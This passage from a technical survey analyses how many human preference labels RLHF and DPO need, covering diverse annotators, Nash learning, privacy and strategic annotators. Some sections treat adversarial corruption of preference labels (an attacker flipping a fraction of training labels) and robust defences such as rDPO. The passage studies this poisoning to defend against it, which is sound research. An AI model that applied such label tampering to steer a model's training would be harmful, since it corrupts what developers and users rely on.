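They state a matching lower bound of order Λ√(r/n) for every α. For the plain average, the bound can hold only if its constant shrinks as people are added, because independent errors in different people's rewards partly cancel. Aiyer and Shao's result also shows this, since about log(1/ε) labels per person are enough for an average, whereas the lower bound would require r/ε². Learning each person's reward accurately is necessary for personal policies or for protecting the worst-off person, but a developer who wants only the best average can ask more people instead.

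Another option is to let annotators report a probability for each answer, as Park and colleagues do. In the running example, the majority would report 88% for A and the minority 0.25%. The ordinary average of these reports is 53%, the same as the pooled win rate. Park and colleagues' rule for α = 0 takes a geometric mean and rescales, which averages the log-odds, and gives A 23%. A single report shows how strong a preference is without any repeats, but this depends on whether people can state small probabilities accurately and are willing to state them honestly.

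DPO has no simple equivalent for diverse annotators. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single policy should target the average reward, and that reaching this target requires information about who gave each label. A direct method can converge to the best policy with feedback from every type of user, but they show that no direct loss is both consistent and sample-efficient.

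### What one label per person cannot reveal

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average reward a developer must give up when each person provides a single label. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and prefers a to b with probability σ(B(u(a) − u(b))). B, which they write as β, therefore corresponds to the reward range. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, in the worst case and with unlimited labels.

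Suppose B = 5 and there are many answers, one of which is special. About 20% of people have utility 1 for the special answer and 0 for the rest. The other 80% have utility 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The special answer therefore has an average utility of 0.2, while each of the others has 0.08. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always prefers it and the majority prefers the other answer 62% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between two other answers are also split evenly. The labels look the same whichever answer is special, so a learner can only guess which one it is.

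In the limit of a very small utility for the majority, this construction shows that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(B/2)(1 + e^(−B))/(1 − e^(−B)).

For small B this is close to 1, because the logistic curve is then nearly straight and win rates reflect average utilities. For large B it is about B/2.

If each person labels several pairs, a method might find the special answer from the pattern of one person's choices. But the same lower bound still applies to any method that seldom chooses an answer that loses to every other answer, and this includes pooled reward models.

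### Policies that no other policy beats

The method that achieves this bound, *Nash learning from human feedback*, uses the probability that a random person prefers one answer to another, without fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted alternative. Such a policy exists even if preferences form a cycle. Suppose one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No reward function can reproduce these win rates. Any single answer loses two to one to another, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against every alternative.

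The guarantee has a short proof. The logistic curve lies between its tangent at zero and a chord, which gives, for any utilities u and v,

σ(B(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ B(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(B) − 1/2)/B.

Let u be the utility a person gets from the Nash policy's answer, and v the utility from the answer of the policy with the best average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero when averaged over people and answers. The best average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which equals the lower bound above.

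| Reward range B | Nash policy, and the best possible with one label per person | Upper bound for a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

With finite data, both methods have an additional error of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This error is larger when some answers rarely appear in comparisons. The factors in the table do not depend on n.

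The last column assumes no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of a pooled reward can grow exponentially in B. In one example with B = 10, there are three possible answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b, but 3 people in 10,000 have utility 1 for b and 0 for the others. If c appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards depend mainly on how often a and b beat c. Both almost never do, so the minority is enough to raise b's fitted reward above a's. If the reference policy also hardly ever gives c, the KL limit leaves the learner to choose between a and b. It chooses b, whose average utility is less than 1/300 of a's.

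Nash learning does not fix the problem in the 60/40 example. With two answers, the Nash policy always gives the one that wins more comparisons, so it gives A and earns half the best possible average reward. Its worst-case guarantee is the best available, but it still allows a loss this large.

Zhong and colleagues give a bound for learning a *von Neumann winner* from fixed data with finitely many prompts and answers. They average the parties' win margins, subtract a confidence width and solve the resulting game for each prompt. With A answers and n labels per party, no other policy beats the learned one by a margin of more than A√(C*/n), up to logarithmic factors. The number of labels needed for a margin of ε grows as 1/ε², as it does with a shared reward, but the coverage condition is stricter. The data must include comparisons of the winning policy's answers with those of every possible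 opponent, whereas a reward model can predict the result for an untested pair from other comparisons.

When there is one party and its preferences follow a reward, the winner is the highest-reward answer. In this case, the bound guarantees a win margin but gives little information about reward if the reward range is wide.

### The price of representing groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state a cost for diversity that can be compared directly with the cost of ignoring it. Their method serves different policies to different users according to which of K groups they belong to, and groups may overlap. Each user gives one label on a single prompt with m answers. For every group at once, no fixed policy beats the learned one by a margin of more than ε after about

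(m − 1)(log m + log(K/δ))/(p ε²)

labels, where p is the smallest group's share of the population.

With the paper's constants, 10 answers and a margin of 0.1, a guarantee for the population as a whole requires about 460,000 labels. Extending the guarantee to 100 groups, the smallest with 5% of the population, raises this to about 20 million. Most of the increase occurs because only one label in 20 comes from the smallest group, which multiplies the total by 20. The number of groups multiplies it by only about 2. The constants are surely loose, but they cancel when the two totals are compared.

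The distortion factor remains inside each group, because one label per person does not show how strong their preference is. It falls towards 1 when a group's members share a favourite answer. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that current practice collects 10³ to 10⁴ samples from similar annotators, while true global representation would need 10⁷ to 10⁸. The datasets for InstructGPT and Llama 2 were much larger than the first range. The paper's theorem also concerns a harder goal than representation alone, because it requires robustness to adversarial changes as well. Its exponential lower bound counts computer operations, not labels.

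Their definition of representation requires only that a policy's estimated value be within ε of its average value to the population. For ε = 0.01 and values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 18,000 ratings from randomly chosen people for a given policy, whether the population is a city or the world. Searching among N policies multiplies this number by a factor that grows with log N. A large or divided population does not make the average harder to estimate, provided that the sample is random and people can rate the policy directly.

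Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from labels that AI simulators produce for each person and replace some of them with human labels, giving priority to a designated group and to people whom the simulators represent poorly. Human labels on 20% of comparisons close 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive utility between training on simulated labels alone and training on true ones. The baseline already has separate simulated labels for each person, so the result shows how far AI labels can stand in for human ones, not how many more labels a diverse population needs than a uniform one.

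## What changes when labels are corrupted, private or strategic

Even when annotators share one reward, their labels may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. People press the wrong button, attackers tamper with datasets, and annotators may randomise their answers to protect privacy. Random errors at a known rate increase the number of labels needed. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels causes an error that more data cannot remove. Annotators whose rewards differ may also lie to steer the policy.

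### Labels flipped at random

Suppose each label flips with probability q, independently of everything else. If an answer really wins a comparison with probability p, it now appears to win with probability

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(p − 1/2).

If each label is flipped independently with probability q, the margin by which the better response's chance of being preferred exceeds one half is multiplied by 1 − 2q. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of labels needed is proportional to one over the square of this margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². At q = 0.2 this factor is about 2.8, so detecting a reward gap of 0.2 takes about 1,700 labels instead of 600. At q = 0.4 the factor is 25, and at q = 0.5 the labels contain no information about which response is better.

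Random label flips destroy a larger share of the information in lopsided pairs than in close ones. If one answer wins 99% of the time, flipping each label with probability q = 0.2 divides the Fisher information in a label by about 46, because the random flips far outnumber the 1% of comparisons that the other answer wins.

Ignoring the flips is harmless for a single pair, since majority vote still converges to the better answer. With several answers, it can produce the wrong ranking. At q = 0.2, no answer appears to win more than 80% of the time, so the ordinary MLE estimates a reward gap of 3.5 as 1.3 and a gap of 1 as 0.57. For example, B's reward could be 3.5 above C's and A's reward 3 above C's. If annotators compare B with C directly, but A is linked to C only by a chain of three comparisons, each with a gap of 1, then even with unlimited labels the MLE puts A 1.7 above C and B only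 1.3 above, so it wrongly ranks A first.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate. If ℓ is the loss on the observed label and ℓ′ the loss on the opposite label, their method, rDPO, minimises

((1 − q)ℓ − qℓ′)/(1 − 2q).

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Label smoothing, a popular alternative, adds qℓ′ instead of subtracting it. In effect, it flips the labels a second time, so the margin is multiplied by (1 − 2q)² instead of being restored to its clean value.

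For policies with d weights and data that vary in every direction, rDPO's shortfall in plain reward from the penalised optimum is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2q)) √(d/n),

leaving out coverage, the reward range and η. The number of labels thus grows by 1/(1 − 2q)², as it does for a single pair. At q = 0, rDPO is ordinary DPO and the ordinary rate returns.

If the data leave some direction unexplored, the bound gains a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), which would require 1/ε⁴ labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove a 1/√n rate for the same method in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, so the slower term came from the earlier proof rather than the method.

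Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on continuing film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps on these labels, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99, and both it and rDPO got there within 200 steps. The task was probably too easy to show the predicted 25-fold increase in the number of comparisons needed.

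The correction requires the flip probability q, which is hard to estimate from the labels. When two answers have nearly equal rewards, one can estimate only the product of 1 − 2q and the reward gap, not each factor separately. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning q by cross-validation.

### Labels changed by an adversary

An adversary who chooses which labels to change can do more damage than random flips. Zhou and colleagues allow the adversary to inspect the whole dataset and then change up to a fraction α of the labels.

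More data cannot solve this problem. If the better of two answers wins 55% of comparisons, an adversary who changes 6% of the labels can make it appear to lose. An adversary who can change only 1% of the labels (α = 0.01) can still hide any reward gap below about 0.04, however large n is.

For a linear reward, the error in the weights, in the norm of M, is at most of order

(1/γ)(√α + √(d/n)).

The term √(d/n) is the ordinary error, and √α is the part that remains as n grows. The √α term arises because errors in the labels shift the gradient of the loss. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing a share α of the labels shifts the gradient by at most √α in the norm of M⁻¹.

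This is worse than a shift of α because the adversary can concentrate on rare features. In the earlier example, only 10% of comparisons concerned politeness, so changing 5% of all labels can corrupt half the evidence about politeness. If every direction has variance of at least ξ in the data, the remaining error is at most of order α/(γξ). Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this dependence on α and ξ is the best possible.

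With d = 2,048 and α = 0.01, the two terms are equal at about 205,000 labels. Collecting ten times as many labels reduces their sum by only a third. When α = 0, pessimistic MLE and DPO both return to the ordinary rate, although the bound for DPO still requires all-policy coverage.

The log loss is especially sensitive to corrupted labels because it has no upper limit. If a model gives the observed label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that label is 6.9. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log loss in χPO with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1. It extends the analysis beyond linear rewards but assumes a weaker adversary, with each label independently having a probability α of being drawn from an arbitrary distribution. Like χPO, the method needs only single-policy coverage, and its rate is 1/√n when labels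 are flipped purely at random.

### Annotators who randomise their own labels

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can reveal about one person's data. In its *local* form, annotators randomise their labels before the developer sees them. The privacy level is ρ if no report is more than e^ρ times as likely under one true preference as under the other. A smaller ρ gives stronger privacy. (Papers on privacy usually write ε for ρ.)

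The standard method, *randomised response*, reports the true label with probability e^ρ/(1 + e^ρ) and the opposite label otherwise. This is random flipping at a known rate, q = 1/(1 + e^ρ), so the number of labels grows by

1/(1 − 2q)² = ((e^ρ + 1)/(e^ρ − 1))².

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that the same factor applies to the fast rate for penalised learning. Their algorithm is KL-PCB with the flips built into the likelihood. For rewards between 0 and B, it needs about

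η D*² e^B (log N)/((1 − 2q)² ε)

labels, where ε is again the suboptimality. As ρ grows, q goes to zero and the ordinary η/ε rate returns. When the learner gathers its own comparisons, its total penalised loss over T rounds grows like log T, multiplied by the same privacy factor.

According to the paper's abstract, privacy multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(e^ρ − 1)². This factor matches the paper's lower bound, up to constants, for ρ up to about 1, but it can't be achieved when privacy is weak, because at ρ = 5 a randomised label would have to be more than 20,000 times as informative as a clean one.

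Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 38,821 comparisons at three privacy levels. The table also shows how much privacy hinders learning in theory when the compared answers are nearly equal.

| ρ | Labels flipped | Increase in labels needed | Clean labels of equal value | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401-fold | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7-fold | 2,300 | 55.4% |
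| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7-fold | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model had a win rate of 53.8% before preference training, so the labels did not help at the strictest privacy level. DPO without privacy reached 70.4%, but Wu and colleagues do not report a result for their own algorithm without privacy. The gap between 60.7% and 70.4% therefore combines the loss due to privacy with the difference between the methods.

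The effect of corruption also depends on whether it happens before or after annotators randomise their labels for privacy. If an adversary changes labels afterwards, correcting for the random flips also magnifies the adversary's changes, and the corruption term in Zhou and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), which is about 4 at ρ = 0.5. They suspect that the true penalty for the √α term is only the square root of this factor. If the adversary changes labels before the randomisation, the corruption term does not grow.

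### Privacy with a trusted developer

Under *central* differential privacy, the developer sees the raw data but must train a model that would come out nearly the same if any one record were different. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the whole record this way, including the prompt and both answers. Prompts can reveal far more than labels. In one of the paper's examples, a 35-year-old software engineer asks about medication for Parkinson's disease.

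Developers who fit a reward privately add noise only during that fit. They then derive the policy from the private reward without using the data again, so this step causes no further privacy loss. Training the policy itself privately is harder because one record can have an unlimited effect on the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. Developers have to clip large gradients, which distorts training. With a linear reward and features of length at most L, no record's gradient exceeds 2L, so fitting the reward privately can avoid this distortion.

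The penalised loss is at most of order

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ρ²),

up to logarithms. The term ηd/n is the ordinary rate for a linear reward, and it is all that remains without privacy. The privacy cost is added to it instead of multiplying it, and it shrinks faster as n grows, because each record has only a 1/n share of the influence on the average gradient. By this formula, privacy stops being the main source of error once n exceeds 1/ρ², or 100 records at ρ = 0.1. Local privacy at the same ρ raises the number of labels about 400-fold at any accuracy.

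That threshold is too low when there are many features. The bound treats L and λ as constants, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature differences. But λ is at most 4L²/d. The standard guarantee for private gradient descent contains a factor of L²/λ, so for a fixed L the privacy term grows at least as fast as d², and the threshold rises to at least d/ρ². With 2,048 features and ρ = 0.1, that is about 205,000 records. For a fixed η and n above about d/ρ, Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound with the same two terms as their upper bound, but it too leaves out L and λ.

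They compared their method with private DPO in a simulation with 7 features and ρ = 1. With η = 0.5 and 1,000 comparisons, their method had a penalised loss of 0.024, while private DPO's was 0.270, nearly five times that of the untouched reference policy. With η = 2 and only 100 comparisons, private DPO had the lower loss, 0.176 against 0.323. A weak penalty lets the policy follow errors in the private reward more closely.

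### Annotators who misreport

If annotators share a reward and the developer maximises it, they have no reason to lie. They can have one when their rewards differ. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators whose rewards are linear in the same d features. Each annotator gives n labels, and the developer wants to maximise their average reward.

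In one example, the policy can give answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer b, with features (3/4, 0). One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. With honest labels, the developer chooses a, which has the higher average reward and gives each annotator 0.5. If the first annotator labels as if their weights were (1, −1), their false dislike of the second feature cancels the other annotator's preference for it. The developer then chooses b, which gives the first annotator 0.75 and the second 0.

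A method is *strategyproof* if honest labelling is every annotator's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited labels. They treat the learning method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As they state the theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. Average reward can be low in both cases, because the favoured voter may want something everyone else dislikes and both fixed alternatives may be nearly worthless.

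This worst case arises only when there are many possible answers. Choosing uniformly at random among m answers is strategyproof, and if no reward is negative, its expected reward is at least 1/m of the best average. With two answers, this guarantees at least half of the best average, however many annotators there are.

Assuming that policies can set the average level of each feature independently also avoids the impossibility. Annotators can then vote on each feature separately, and if the median weight is used, they gain nothing by exaggerating. An annotator who likes long answers and whose weight on length is already above the median cannot move the median by reporting a larger weight.

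The proposed algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, fits weights and a confidence set for each annotator. It then considers every feature-by-feature median of weights drawn from those sets, and returns the policy with the highest value under its least favourable median. Estimation errors still leave a small incentive to lie, because they can move the median. The gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n) times a coverage factor, which must account for all policies because a lie could lead the algorithm to return any of them.

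With honest labels, the stated loss is at most of order

√(d/k) + kΛ√(d/n),

where Λ is the largest coverage factor of the best policy in any annotator's data. For a single annotator, Kleine Buening and colleagues recover the ordinary rate, Λ√(d/n). If k honest annotators share a reward, the term √(d/k) disappears but the factor k remains. Pooling their labels would give Λ√(d/(kn)), so the guarantee requires k³ times as many labels in total, or 1,000 times as many for 10 annotators.

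Most of those extra labels come from the separate confidence sets and the proof, rather than from using a median. For a single weight, a plain median of many honest estimates needs only about 57% more labels than their average to be equally accurate.

The term √(d/k) also requires the median and average weights to be equal in the population, a condition the theorem does not state. The term bounds the difference between the two, which does not shrink with k unless that condition holds. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred A by 2 and 40% preferred B by 6. The median favours A, which loses 1.2 in average reward however many annotators take part. A symmetric distribution of weights would make the median and average equal.

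### When the choice model is wrong

Honest and consistent annotators can also make choices that do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula for any reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the resulting error in DPO from the errors caused by a limited model and by limited data. More labels reduce the error from limited data, and a larger network can reduce the error from a limited model, but neither fixes the mismatch between the formula and the annotators' choices.

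In the cycle described earlier, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. Its average log loss is 0.057 above the lowest possible value, however large the model or dataset is.

A small departure from the Bradley-Terry formula need not increase the number of labels much. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims the opposite for ranking m items from random pairs. If the smallest reward gap is Δ, ranking them under the Bradley-Terry model takes about (m log m)/Δ² comparisons. According to Guo's theorem, any departure of size ν > 0 from the model's win probabilities raises this number to at least order m²/ν².

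The theorem cannot hold as stated, because its bound grows without limit as ν goes to zero, which would mean that an almost perfect model needs more data than a badly wrong one. Ranking the items by their share of wins is a direct counterexample when ν is a small enough fraction of Δ and the reward range is fixed. A departure of at most ν changes each item's expected share of wins by at most ν, so the ranking still works with about (m log m)/Δ² comparisons. In Guo's own simulation with 100 items and ν = 0.01, about 15,000 comparisons were enough, whereas m²/ν² is 100 million.

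Guo's proof mixes Bradley-Terry probabilities with a share ν of arbitrary ones, which is the kind of corruption *SquareχPO* covers. In that setting, a small ν limits the accuracy that more labels can achieve, but as ν goes to zero, the limit disappears and the ordinary rate returns.
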